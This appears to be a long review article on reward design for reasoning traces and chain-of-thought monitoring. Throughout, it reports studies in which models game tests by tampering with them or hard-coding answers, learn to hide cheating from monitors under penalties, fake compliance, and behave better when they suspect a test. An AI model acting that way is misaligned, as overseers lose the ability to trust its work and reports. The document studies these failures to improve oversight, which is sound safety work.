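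With 8-billion-parameter models, this method reached 76.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 46.1% for GRPO and 61.3% for the strongest competing training method. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, the figures were 64.3%, 40.4% and 55.6%. The agents were also trained separately to undo their actions, so the reward doesn't explain the whole gain, but performance fell clearly on every task set when Hua and colleagues removed the reward.

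Hua and colleagues also tested how GRPO groups actions for comparison. An exploratory action is rewarded later than the final action it makes possible, so discounting lowers its return. If both are in the same group, exploring looks worse even when success depends on it. They therefore compare actions only if the agent took them in the same state after the same number of earlier visits. Without this separation, exploration increased at first and then collapsed, along with the success rate. Even a well-designed exploration reward can fail because of how actions are grouped.

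### Scoring the action against the evidence

These designs differ in how much the environment can check. The rules in *RLVMR* and the true states in *VAGEN* come from the environment. Su and colleagues' process stage checks only that calls and answers parse. Completeness and the score from Fan, Feng and colleagues' judge depend on a model's judgement, and the value of exploration is a learned estimate. The agents in *VAGEN* gamed the reward even though it was tied to the true state, because a language model still had to interpret their sentences.

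Sin and colleagues removed the text from the reward. In one of their tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so it must be under cup 2 or cup 4, with equal probability. The simulator can work out these probabilities exactly, because it knows every possible arrangement and what each action would reveal. Let $b$ be the probabilities given everything the agent has seen. The reward for taking action $u$ is

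$$R = \log \pi^*(u \mid b)$$

where $\pi^*$ is a computed teacher. It looks ahead to compare the value of answering now with the value of gathering more evidence, and gives high probability to the better actions. Suppose the cylinder is actually under cup 4. Four possible turns then receive these scores:

| Answers the agent lists | Action | Reward from the evidence | Judge who knows the truth | Outcome reward |
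|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2 and 4 | Lifts cup 2 | 0.00 | 0.5 | Decided later |
| All cups | Lifts cup 2 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Decided later |
| Cups 2 and 4 | Answers cup 4 | −7.42 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cup 4 | Answers cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 | 1 |

The judge scores the share of listed claims that are true, so an unjustified guess that turns out to be right gets the top mark from both the judge and the outcome reward. The evidence-based reward penalises the guess whether or not it is right. Training compares several turns sampled from the same position, so luck later in the episode doesn't affect the comparison.

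This reward raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of tasks, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Training with GRPO on outcomes alone lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. A third method, which combined outcome reward with scores from a judge that had access to the ground truth, raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points. The judge evidently helped even though it rewarded guesses, but agents trained with it gave 56% to 83% of their answers too early, compared with 44% to 46% for agents trained with the evidence-based reward. These two methods also differed in their training algorithm and in how they sampled turns, so the source of the reward may not explain the entire difference.

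A cleaner comparison comes from Sin and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-VL-4B, where they varied what the reward covered:

| What the reward scored | Hidden-object and grid games | Unseen visual puzzles | Unseen kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| The action | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| The action and the list of possible answers | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
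| The list only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

Rewarding only the list produced no gain on the games and made the agent worse on the two unseen sets, even though the reward came from exact probabilities rather than a judge. Rewarding the list as well as the action made the lists more accurate. On the games, they named exactly the remaining possibilities on 57% of turns, compared with 39% when only the action was rewarded. But the agent then relied too much on its list. When the list contained one answer but the evidence still allowed several, it answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% for the agent rewarded only for its actions. So even an exact check on the reasoning can distort behaviour if the agent learns to act on statements that are still often wrong.

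The action reward taught the agents when to stop gathering evidence, a narrower effect than the accuracy gains might suggest. After training, they rarely committed to an answer while their own list still contained several. They didn't learn to gather evidence more efficiently, and on the games they gathered it about as fast as they would have by making random legal moves. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than the untrained model's.

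The reward also favors caution, because it penalizes an unnecessary extra step very little and an early answer heavily. The trained agents ended 9% to 11% of episodes without any answer, compared with 1% to 2% for untrained models that wrote the same kind of list. A developer can compute this reward only in a simulator that can enumerate the possible answers, which rules out training directly on the open web. However, the learned caution can transfer. On the kitchen tasks, which had no exact probabilities and were not used in training, the trained agents' accuracy was still 14 to 33 points higher than that of the untrained models without a list.

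## Penalising what the reasoning says

Most developers have no simulator that can check an agent's statements against the facts, but any developer can base a reward on the wording of a reasoning trace. The reward can depend on the language the model reasons in, whether the trace mentions a plan to cheat, or whether it cites the developer's rules. The risk depends largely on whether the model can earn the reward by changing its words without changing its behaviour.

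### Reasoning in one language

The language reward that DeepSeek added to make R1's traces readable is a mild case of penalising what the reasoning says. It depends only on the share of words in the target language, so a 300-word trace with 30 foreign words gets a reward of 0.9.

To measure how much this reward lowers performance, *DeepSeek-R1* compares training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but kept its language consistent when the reward was used. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

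The language-consistency reward probably does little harm, because a model can put a thought into English without leaving any of it out. The reward also doesn't depend on what the model is doing, so it gives a cheating model no extra reason to hide the fact. But it can't make a trace informative, since irrelevant English text gets full marks. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the same work, that R1 may still reason in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

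Another part of R1's training came closer to penalising the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek graded helpfulness on the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but checked the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content. A model could therefore lose reward for working through a dangerous request in its reasoning, even if it then refused.

### The incentive to cheat silently

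Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4, while tampering with the tests earns 0.9. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning trace, and the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the trace contains an explicit plan to cheat.

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty of 0.6 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
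| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and says so | 0.9 | 0.3 | −4.1 |
| Cheats and says nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The penalty makes stated cheating earn less than honest work, as the developer intended, but silent cheating still earns 0.9. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it doesn't change the last row. The penalty also makes silent cheating the only optimal policy, whereas before, the two kinds of cheating earned the same reward and the agent had nothing to gain by hiding its plan.

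The penalty can still look like a success for a while. Suppose the agent starts out working honestly in 30% of attempts, cheating openly in 68% and cheating silently in 2%. With a penalty of 0.6, its average reward is

$$0.30 \times 0.4 + 0.68 \times 0.3 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.342$$

Honest work scores 0.058 above this average and open cheating scores 0.042 below it, so training makes honest work more common. Silent cheating scores 0.558 above the average, but it is so rare that the developer may not notice it growing. As open cheating disappears and silent cheating spreads, the average rises above 0.4. Honest work is then below average, and training discourages it.

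Three conditions would change this result:

- *The agent can't cheat without writing the plan down.* If silent attempts at cheating succeed only 30% of the time, they earn 0.3 and honest work wins.
- *The developer closes the loophole.* If tampering no longer makes the tests pass, it earns nothing, whether or not the trace mentions it.
- *Honest work pays more than cheating.* An agent that solves 95% of its tasks honestly would lose reward by tampering.

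The penalty changes which policy is best only under the first condition. Under the other two, honest work would be the best policy anyway, and the penalty could at most help the agent find it sooner.

It is uncertain how often the first condition holds. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks on which a model has to think out loud from tasks on which it merely tends to. In the Transformer architecture behind nearly all leading models, information flows only upwards through the layers while the model computes a token, so a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point. Sophisticated sabotage may need such a chain, but disabling a test usually doesn't. The condition also holds less often as models get better at solving problems without writing anything. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar,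 Bakker and colleagues (2026) regard this improvement as already casting doubt on the future of monitoring.

A monitor's mistakes add to the problem. An honest agent might write that it could edit the tests but shouldn't. If the monitor flags this, the agent is penalised for rejecting the temptation and learns to leave such remarks out. The developer also loses evidence about honest attempts.

### OpenAI's test of the penalty

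OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a reasoning model for the content of its reasoning. They gave the model partly finished code repositories and told it to make all the unit tests pass. The model alternated between writing out its reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files.

At first the researchers only monitored the model, using GPT-4o, which caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. The model often said outright that it intended to cheat. During this training it found two ways of cheating that worked in nearly every environment, and its cheating rate shot up each time. Both times, the rate fell sharply after the team fixed the underlying bug.

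In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the model a lower reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor, and compared it with a model trained without this penalty. The penalised model completed more tasks honestly and cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor missed almost all of it.

These results fit the incentive example well, including the early gains. They are less extreme than the example's optimum, in which the agent always cheats silently, perhaps because silent cheating was harder to learn or because training stopped before it had fully spread. According to thezvi's essay on the study, *The Most Forbidden Technique*, honest success eventually declined both with and without the penalty, as cheating took over.

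To isolate the effect of supervising the reasoning, OpenAI let the monitor read the reasoning but not the actions. A monitor that also read the actions could have caught some of the silent cheating, so the study doesn't show that the model could escape every form of oversight. It does show that a developer can't tell whether cheating has stopped from a falling rate of flagged reasoning alone. The researchers had another way to identify cheating in this setting, but a developer in ordinary training may have only the monitor.

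### Penalising the behaviour instead

A penalty that also applies to silent cheating changes the incentive. If a detector catches a fraction $c$ of silent cheating and the penalty is $p$, silent cheating earns $0.9 - cp$ on average, and honest work earns more when $cp$ exceeds 0.5. A penalty of 0.6 then requires a detector that catches more than 83% of cases. A penalty of 2 requires one that catches more than 25%, but a larger penalty also takes more reward from honest work that is wrongly flagged.

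*HACKTRACE* (2026) tested a penalty of this kind, using a detector trained on what models did rather than on what they said they intended. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems with the reward

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests, $\psi$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The prompt permitted cheating, so the model readily learned to do it. With ordinary GRPO, 82% to 91% of its passing programs were cheats. With a $\lambda$ of 2 or 10, the share was 1% to 5%, and honest passes became more common.

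Weak penalties did not suppress the cheating, as expected from the incentives. With a $\lambda$ of 0.2, a cheat still earns 0.8 even when the detector is certain about it. With a $\lambda$ of 2, a cheat that the detector scores above 0.5 earns less than an honest failure, which earns zero.

A separate judge, GPT-5.4, decided which passes were cheats, so the result doesn't rest on the detector's own scores. It supports penalising behaviour rather than admissions. But the training was short, at 120 steps with eight attempts each, or 960 attempts in all, and a model might learn to exploit this detector too with longer training.

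### How much pressure is too much?

OpenAI concluded from its study that developers should not apply strong pressure to the reasoning of their most capable models. It found that light pressure could make models both more capable and better behaved, but it predicts that these gains will give way to concealment as the pressure grows, and that developers will struggle to tell when this begins. OpenAI suggests that developers who worry about showing raw reasoning to users have a separate model summarise or clean it up, so that the original can stay unrestricted.

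The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar advice in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026): all else equal, developers should prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice". Not all developers follow this advice. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers of downloadable models train them, describes one developer that trains reasoning heavily against a reward model and has had to keep catching the model exploiting that reward model.

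thezvi takes the stricter view that developers should reward only the final output, and should never train on the reasoning or use any technique for inspecting it in training. In this view, a model under pressure first avoids detection by behaving well, because that is easier to learn, and later by fooling the monitor, so light pressure only delays the failure. The essay quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, who makes the narrower claim that training against a fixed monitor will probably produce a model that cheats covertly.

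This view also predicts harm from indirect uses of the monitor. If a developer fixes only the loopholes that the monitor finds, the remaining ones will tend to be those it can't find, and training will steer the model towards them. OpenAI's researchers raised the same possibility but had found no evidence of it. A complete ban on using the monitor's findings would have a serious drawback, because fixing loopholes removes the reward for cheating, and it worked both times in OpenAI's training. Fixing a loophole also never rewards the model for hiding its intentions in an individual attempt. The selection effect is therefore a weak reason to leave known loopholes open, though it is a reason to look for loopholes in other ways too.

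Keeping reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to protect it. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalising final outputs alone can also change the reasoning, because the same parameters often produce both. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that a new model may inherit uninformative reasoning from older models if it trains on their text. It concludes that activists and company staff shouldn't focus too heavily on preventing direct training on reasoning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, points out that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to write its deception down.

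Korbak and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers from the main AI companies and several research organisations, decline to endorse a firm ban on supervising reasoning. They value ungraded reasoning because it can contain things that the model would lose reward for putting in its answer. But they also think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising reasoning could make models substantially safer. If a method greatly improved behaviour and made monitoring only slightly less effective, they say, a developer might reasonably use it. The dispute is therefore partly about measurement, because a developer can weigh the two effects only if both can be measured.

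### Teaching a model to reason about rules

OpenAI itself supervises reasoning in another way. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches models the text of the company's safety rules and how to apply them before answering. It has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant rules in the model's prompt, collect responses whose reasoning refers to them, and use a reward model that knows the rules to filter out poor ones.
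3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining responses, reasoning included, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model as an additional source of reward.

Step 3 trains directly on the content of the reasoning, but it does so by having the model imitate examples of how to think about a rule, with no reward for leaving a thought out. The incentive in step 4 depends on whether the reward model grades the reasoning as well as the answer, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify. If it grades only the answer, the model being trained gains nothing by making its reasoning sound compliant. If it grades both, the model being trained could earn reward by citing the rules and then ignoring them.

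Supporters of this approach predict that a model that has learned to reason about rules will follow them in situations it never saw in training. The first results were encouraging, with OpenAI's o1 model refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. Simply training a model to refuse more often wouldn't make it refuse fewer harmless requests.

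OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports a later test on *scheming*, in which a model pretends to follow its instructions while secretly pursuing something else. Researchers taught o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the study, found that in the remaining failures the models sometimes acted covertly without reasoning about the rules, and sometimes reasoned about them and acted covertly anyway. In a few very rare cases, they invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. So reasoning about rules usually accompanied good behaviour in these tests but did not guarantee it.

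The size of the improvement is also uncertain. After the training, the models reasoned more often about whether they were being tested, and they may have behaved better in some cases only because they suspected a test. OpenAI notes that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, but the method trains that same reasoning. If the training taught a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its trace, the results would overstate the improvement.

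Deliberative alignment also doesn't change the reward for the task. Suppose a developer teaches the coding agent a rule against tampering with tests, then resumes training on the original reward. Tampering still earns a reward of 0.9, while honest work earns 0.4. The agent would start with better habits and might tamper too rarely for training to reinforce it, but each successful attempt would still make tampering more likely.

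### Rewarding disclosure

Anwar and colleagues disagree that developers should leave reasoning alone. They argue that training shapes a trace to help the model earn reward, and that nothing in this process preserves the information a monitor needs. If so, developers should train for legible, informative reasoning as they train for other good behaviour. On this view, ungraded traces will often become less useful, and a suitable objective can make them useful again, even to monitors not used in training.

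OpenAI calls monitorable reasoning an important part of its safety strategy in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but it has reported in the system card for its Astra model that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. This is consistent with the first prediction. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the finding and says monitoring is likely to get harder still. The decline alone doesn't show what caused it, so we can't tell from it whether training on the reasoning would have prevented it.

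Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, tested a reward that reverses the penalty on admissions. They added a pressure to each prompt, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. One call to a judge model checked whether the final answer went along with the pressure, and a separate call checked whether the reasoning openly attributed the answer to it. GRPO then used these rewards:

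| Final answer | Reasoning openly attributes the answer to the pressure | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Goes along with the pressure | +4 | −2 |
| Doesn't | −2 | 0 |

The reward no longer favours silence, because a model that goes along with the pressure gets six more points if it discloses this. But the reward also favours giving in. A model that resists an incentive to deceive gets 0, while one that deceives and explains why in its reasoning gets 4. Replacing the 4 with 0 would keep the incentive to disclose without rewarding the deception.

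One of Fu and colleagues' examples shows how disclosure can improve while behaviour stays the same. In the prompt, an app secretly collected its users' data, and downloads would suffer unless the advertising stressed privacy. The original model's reasoning rejected deception, but its answer promoted the app's privacy. After training, the model gave much the same answer, but its reasoning now linked the choice to downloads. Three monitors detected the influence of downloads in every reading of the new reasoning, compared with one reading in twelve for the original.

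This is hard to measure across many prompts because a model might have given the same answer without the pressure. Suppose it gives the targeted answer 80% of the time with the pressure and 40% without, and the monitor flags 70% of the targeted answers. Out of 100 attempts with the pressure, the model gives 80 targeted answers and the monitor flags 56 of them. If the pressure caused 40 of the 80, the flags might cover all 40 or as few as 16, so the monitor's true catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Fu and colleagues calculated both limits and multiplied each by the share of other answers that the monitor correctly left unflagged.

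In the experiments, three monitors each scored three trained models on tasks that were not in the training. With the disclosure reward, both versions of the score rose in all nine combinations of model and monitor. The more cautious version rose by 0.1 to 25 points out of 100. Two methods that used no reward, and instead taught disclosure through a copy of the model with extra guidance, also raised the scores in nearly every combination. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit without a reward that favours giving in.

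The researchers planted the influences in these experiments themselves, so the judge knew what to look for. In the coding example, a developer who could recognise every undisclosed cheat in order to reward disclosure could penalise the cheating instead. The method is most valuable if models trained to disclose known influences also disclose unknown ones. The gains on unseen tasks are some evidence for this, but Fu and colleagues did not test models that were trying to conceal their reasons or evade a monitor.

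Anwar and colleagues came closer to that case. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor, and trained it further with a reward for reasoning that helps predict the output. After this training, cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6% of attempts, and the share of cheats the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% to about 17% of attempts, while the share of attempts that solved the problem properly rose from 11.2% to 48.6%.

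So concealment learned under a monitor's penalty is at least partly reversible. But the repair training had no reward for passing tests and no penalty from the monitor, so it did not reward silent cheating. Anwar and colleagues leave open how well the gains would survive further training, and returning to the original rewards would restore the incentive that produced the concealment.

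## Rewarding reasoning that predicts the action

A developer can also reward a trace for how well it predicts the action that follows, without judging the trace's content. A reader can guess a Sokoban agent's moves if it writes that it will go beneath the box and push it up, but not if it writes that it will consider the walls carefully. A reward for predictability therefore favours specific plans over stock phrases. It would favour an openly stated plan to cheat just as much, so unlike a penalty for admitting to cheating, it doesn't give the agent a reason to hide such plans.

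*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a reward that needs no labels or judge.

### Measuring the connection

The quantity they reward is *conditional mutual information*. It is the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, for a reader who already knows the prompt. In symbols,

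$$I(O;Z\mid X) = H(O\mid X) - H(O\mid X,Z)$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output and $H$ the remaining uncertainty. (RAGEN-2 measured how much a trace depends on the situation. This measures how much the output depends on the trace.)

Suppose a coding model writes a general program half the time and hard-codes the test answers the other half, and its programs differ in no other way. If the trace always reveals which it will do, the mutual information between trace and program is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the traces look the same either way, it is zero. It is also zero if the model hard-codes every time, even if every trace openly describes the hard-coding, because the output is then predictable without the trace. It is 0.69 again if the trace describes a general program exactly when the model is about to hard-code the answers, because the measure depends on how well the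 trace predicts the output, whether or not the trace is true.

To estimate it for a single attempt, the training code compares how probable the model finds its output after its own trace with how probable it finds the same output after other traces for the same prompt. For attempt $i$ in a group of $K$,

$$\hat I_i = \ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)$$

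where $\pi$ is the model's probability and the average includes the attempt's own trace. With two attempts, the reward works out as follows:

| Probability of the output after its own trace | After the other trace | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ +0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92 |

The estimate can't exceed $\ln K$, where $K$ is the group size. This limit is 2.77 for the groups of 16 that Anwar and colleagues used. GRPO already generates the group, so the method needs no extra attempts, but the code has to score all 16 outputs under all 16 traces.

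The code then divides the estimate by the number of tokens in the output, so that long outputs don't earn more, multiplies the result by a constant $a$ and caps the reward at $b$. On the coding task, $a$ was 20 and $b$ was 0.5. An estimate of 0.47 for a 47-token program would be 0.01 per token, giving a reward of 0.2.

### Three tasks with a loophole

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks, each with a known flaw in the task reward:

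| Task | What the task reward checks | How a model can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs | Two unit tests shown in the prompt (a third is hidden) | Return the two expected answers and nothing else |
| Hard mathematics problems | Whether the answer is correct or negative | Give any negative number |
| Translating mathematical statements into Lean, a formal proof language | Whether the translation compiles | Write a trivial statement, such as one that just asserts "True" |

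They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. To make sure the models found the loopholes, they first fine-tuned the coding model on examples of cheating and hinted in the mathematics prompt that negative answers receive a higher reward. A monitor, also a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, read the prompt and the trace but not the output. In some runs, they rewarded the model being trained more when the monitor found no sign of cheating, the same kind of pressure as in OpenAI's 2025 study.

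Each cell gives the share of attempts that cheated, the share that truly succeeded, and the monitor's accuracy, all in per cent:

| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 95.7 / 3.3 / 92.5 | 99.1 / 0.6 / 31.9 | 85.1 / 13.6 / 16.0 |
| Task and monitor | 72.0 / 25.4 / 28.5 | 96.9 / 1.4 / 6.4 | 98.4 / 0.6 / 0.8 |
| Task, monitor and information | 11.9 / 71.2 / 88.9 | 1.3 / 19.0 / 94.3 | 25.8 / 23.3 / 51.2 |
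| A reward without the flaw | 7.0 / 78.3 / 92.1 | 2.6 / 23.6 / 90.2 | 7.2 / 34.1 / 78.7 |

As in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the traces in mathematics and Lean became misleading with the task reward alone, even without any pressure on them. The models wrote sensible derivations and then gave an output that used the loophole. Pressure from the monitor made the traces worse on all three tasks. Adding the information reward cut cheating sharply on all three and brought the Python and mathematics models most of the way to what a flawless reward achieved.

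The monitor's accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. When 11.9% of programs are cheats, a monitor that approves everything is right 88.1% of the time, and the actual monitor was right 88.9% of the time. In mathematics and Lean, approving everything would have been right 98.7% and 74.2% of the time, which is more often than the monitor was. These runs show that the information reward reduced cheating, but not that the monitor got better at catching the cheats that remained.

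### Why cheating fell

The information reward doesn't mention cheating, so the fall needs an explanation. On the Python task, the monitor's verdict was worth +1 or −1. The model trained on the flawless reward passed the two visible tests about 85% of the time, which is a fair guess at what honest work earns. If a silent cheat's trace reveals nothing about its program, the rewards are roughly these:

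| Behaviour | Task and monitor | With up to 0.5 for information |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and explains the program | 1.85 | 2.35 |
| Cheats and says so | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Cheats behind an unrelated trace | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without the information reward, an agent does best by cheating and leaving the cheating out of its reasoning trace. The information reward makes honest work the better policy, because an agent that cheats then loses either the monitor's approval or the reward for a predictive trace.

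This depends on honest work being nearly as successful as cheating. On the mathematics problems, honest work succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and the information reward was capped at 0.1. If the monitor's verdict was worth the same there, honest work earned about 1.34. A silent cheat would have earned about 1.52, even after losing roughly 0.48 because its output contradicted its trace (the cap limits gains from the information reward but not losses). Silent cheating was therefore probably the better policy, but the models didn't learn it in training. With a slightly different setting of $a$, one of three runs began to cheat after about 750 steps, so the low cheating rate in mathematics might not survive much longer training.

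The penalty alone can sometimes help. When Anwar and colleagues switched to a monitor based on Llama 3.1 and described the loophole in its prompt, the model stayed mostly honest in two of three mathematics runs without the information reward. In the third, it still learned to fool the monitor.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A monitor usually looks for one property $Y$ of the output, such as whether a program hard-codes its answers. Anwar and colleagues prove that the information a trace carries about the output is the sum of the information it carries about $Y$, which is $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, and the information it carries about everything else in the output. Neither part can be negative, so a trace that carries no information about the output carries none about $Y$, and no monitor can gain anything by reading it.

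Rewarding a trace for the information it gives about the action isn't enough to make it useful to a monitor, because that information may all be irrelevant to what the monitor is checking. For example, a trace might reveal whether a program will use a loop or recursion, but not whether it will hard-code the answers. The model would still receive the reward. Fu and colleagues make the same objection.

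Anwar and colleagues also show that the best possible monitor that reads the trace is at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$ more accurate than one that sees only the prompt. For example, if the trace carries 0.02 units of information about cheating beyond what is in the prompt, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

Real monitors do worse than the best possible one because they may misunderstand the trace, or may predict the output correctly but misjudge whether it is a cheat. This may have happened in Lean. On the Python task, the information estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together as the model learned to conceal its cheating, with a rank correlation of 0.93. In Lean, the correlation was −0.10, and the information reward helped least.

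### Repairing traces in a separate stage

In a follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues moved the information reward into its own training stage, with no task reward and no monitor.

One approach is to focus on improving the least informative traces. A model can raise its average score by making its clearest traces even clearer, but this does little for oversight. To remove that incentive, every trace above the 75th percentile of its group gets the same reward.

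The other is a limit on how far the model may change what it does after a given trace. Without one, a model could make its outputs predictable by giving old phrases new meanings that only it knows. The limit applies to the $\chi^2$ divergence between the trained model and the original. Suppose that after a certain trace the original model hard-codes half the time, and the trained model does so 80% of the time. Treating these as the only two outputs, the divergence is

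$$\frac{(0.8-0.5)^2}{0.5} + \frac{(0.2-0.5)^2}{0.5} = 0.36$$

At 90% it would be 0.64. The budget in the main coding experiment was 0.4. The model can still write different traces. The information reward updates only the trace tokens and the limit acts only on the output tokens, whereas ordinary GRPO gives both sets of tokens the same advantage.

### What a length penalty costs

Developers often penalise long reasoning to save money, and Anwar and colleagues measured how this affects monitoring. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on science questions with a reward for correct answers and a length penalty. The penalty was fairly gentle, applying only when every answer in the group was correct, and only to answers longer than the group's median. In one evaluation, 200 training steps cut the median trace length from 681 tokens to 230.

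A judge model scored each trace from 0 to 4 for whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer and whether a person could follow it. The combined score fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME mathematics problems. Accuracy on AIME fell much further, from 77.9% to 58.8%, so the penalty had also removed reasoning that the model needed.

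The repair stage recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the lost score and kept 73% of the savings, and accuracy rose to 64.2%. In the compressed trace for one multiple-choice question about neural networks, for example, the model stated that many of the options were false and picked the right one. In the repaired trace, it picked the same option but also went through the others, giving a reason for rejecting most of them.

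A plain reward for longer traces did about as well in this experiment. If only a length penalty has damaged the traces, weakening it may be the simplest remedy.

### Catching cheats without crying wolf

Length explains much less when a model has learned to conceal what it is doing. The previous section described how the repair stage changed a coding model that had learned to cheat while evading a monitor. These are the full results, including versions of the method with a part removed:

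| Model | Average trace, in tokens | Cheats | Solves the problem properly | Share of cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length only | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| No focus on the least informative traces | 182 | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| No limit on changed outputs | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

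The length reward produced traces as long as the full method's, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheats, so longer traces do not explain the improvement.

Dropping the limit raised the catch rate to 54.5%, but it also made the false-alarm rate five times higher. Out of 1,000 attempts with the full method, the monitor would correctly flag about 99 cheats and wrongly flag about 29 other programs, so roughly three flags in four would be right. Without the limit, it would catch about 58 cheats and wrongly flag about 179 other programs, so only one flag in four would be right. The version without the limit would leave fewer cheats undetected, about 49 per 1,000 attempts instead of 167, but it solves only a fifth of the problems, so few developers would want it.

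The results are sensitive to the size of the limit. Anwar and colleagues chose 0.4 based on measurements during training, before the final evaluation. At 0.5, false alarms averaged 14.9% and the share of problems solved fell to 30.4%, with large differences between runs. The catch rate at 0.4 also varied, with a standard error of 7 points over five runs.

### Revelation and replacement

A trace can come to match the output in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call *revelation* and *replacement*. In revelation, the model behaves as it did before, but its trace now reflects that behaviour. In replacement, the model switches to different behaviour and produces a trace that matches it.

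In one of the paper's examples, the task was to convert degrees to radians, and the two visible tests used 90 and 60 degrees. Before the repair, the model gave the correct formula in its trace, but its program returned stored answers for 90 and 60. After the repair, one version of the model still wrote that kind of program, but it now wrote in its trace that it was handling only those specific cases. This is a clear case of revelation, and the monitor flagged it. Another repaired version wrote a correct program instead, which is replacement.

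Both happened on a large scale. Nearly all the original model's cheats compared the input with a value from a visible test. For cheats of this kind, the catch rate rose from 1.4% to 42.4%, so the traces revealed the same behaviour more often. To study replacement, Anwar and colleagues had the original model write programs from the repaired models' traces. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% using its own traces. The repaired models solved 48.2% with the same traces. The original model could already write correct programs when given a trace that described one, and the repair mainly changed the traces written before the programs.

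The replacement of cheating with honest work shows that this reward changes the model's behaviour. The change happened to help here because honest work was easy to predict from the reasoning and easy for the model to adopt. The reward doesn't favour good behaviour, and the model moves towards whatever predictable behaviour it can adopt most easily. In the runs without the limit, the model replaced many cheats with ordinary wrong answers. If an agent does something useful but explains it badly, the reward could lead it to do something worse that it explains well.

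Anwar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been fine-tuned on invented documents until it hid product defects from customers and kept the plan out of its reasoning. The repair reduced outright denials of a defect from 55.6% of cases to 24.5%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before the repair.

The method also helped with a model that had not been deliberately damaged. Training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests made it easier for a monitor to predict from partial traces whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe cases equally, rose by 5 to 11 points, although the traces got slightly shorter. Unsafe responses became less common on two of the sets and stayed about as common on the third.

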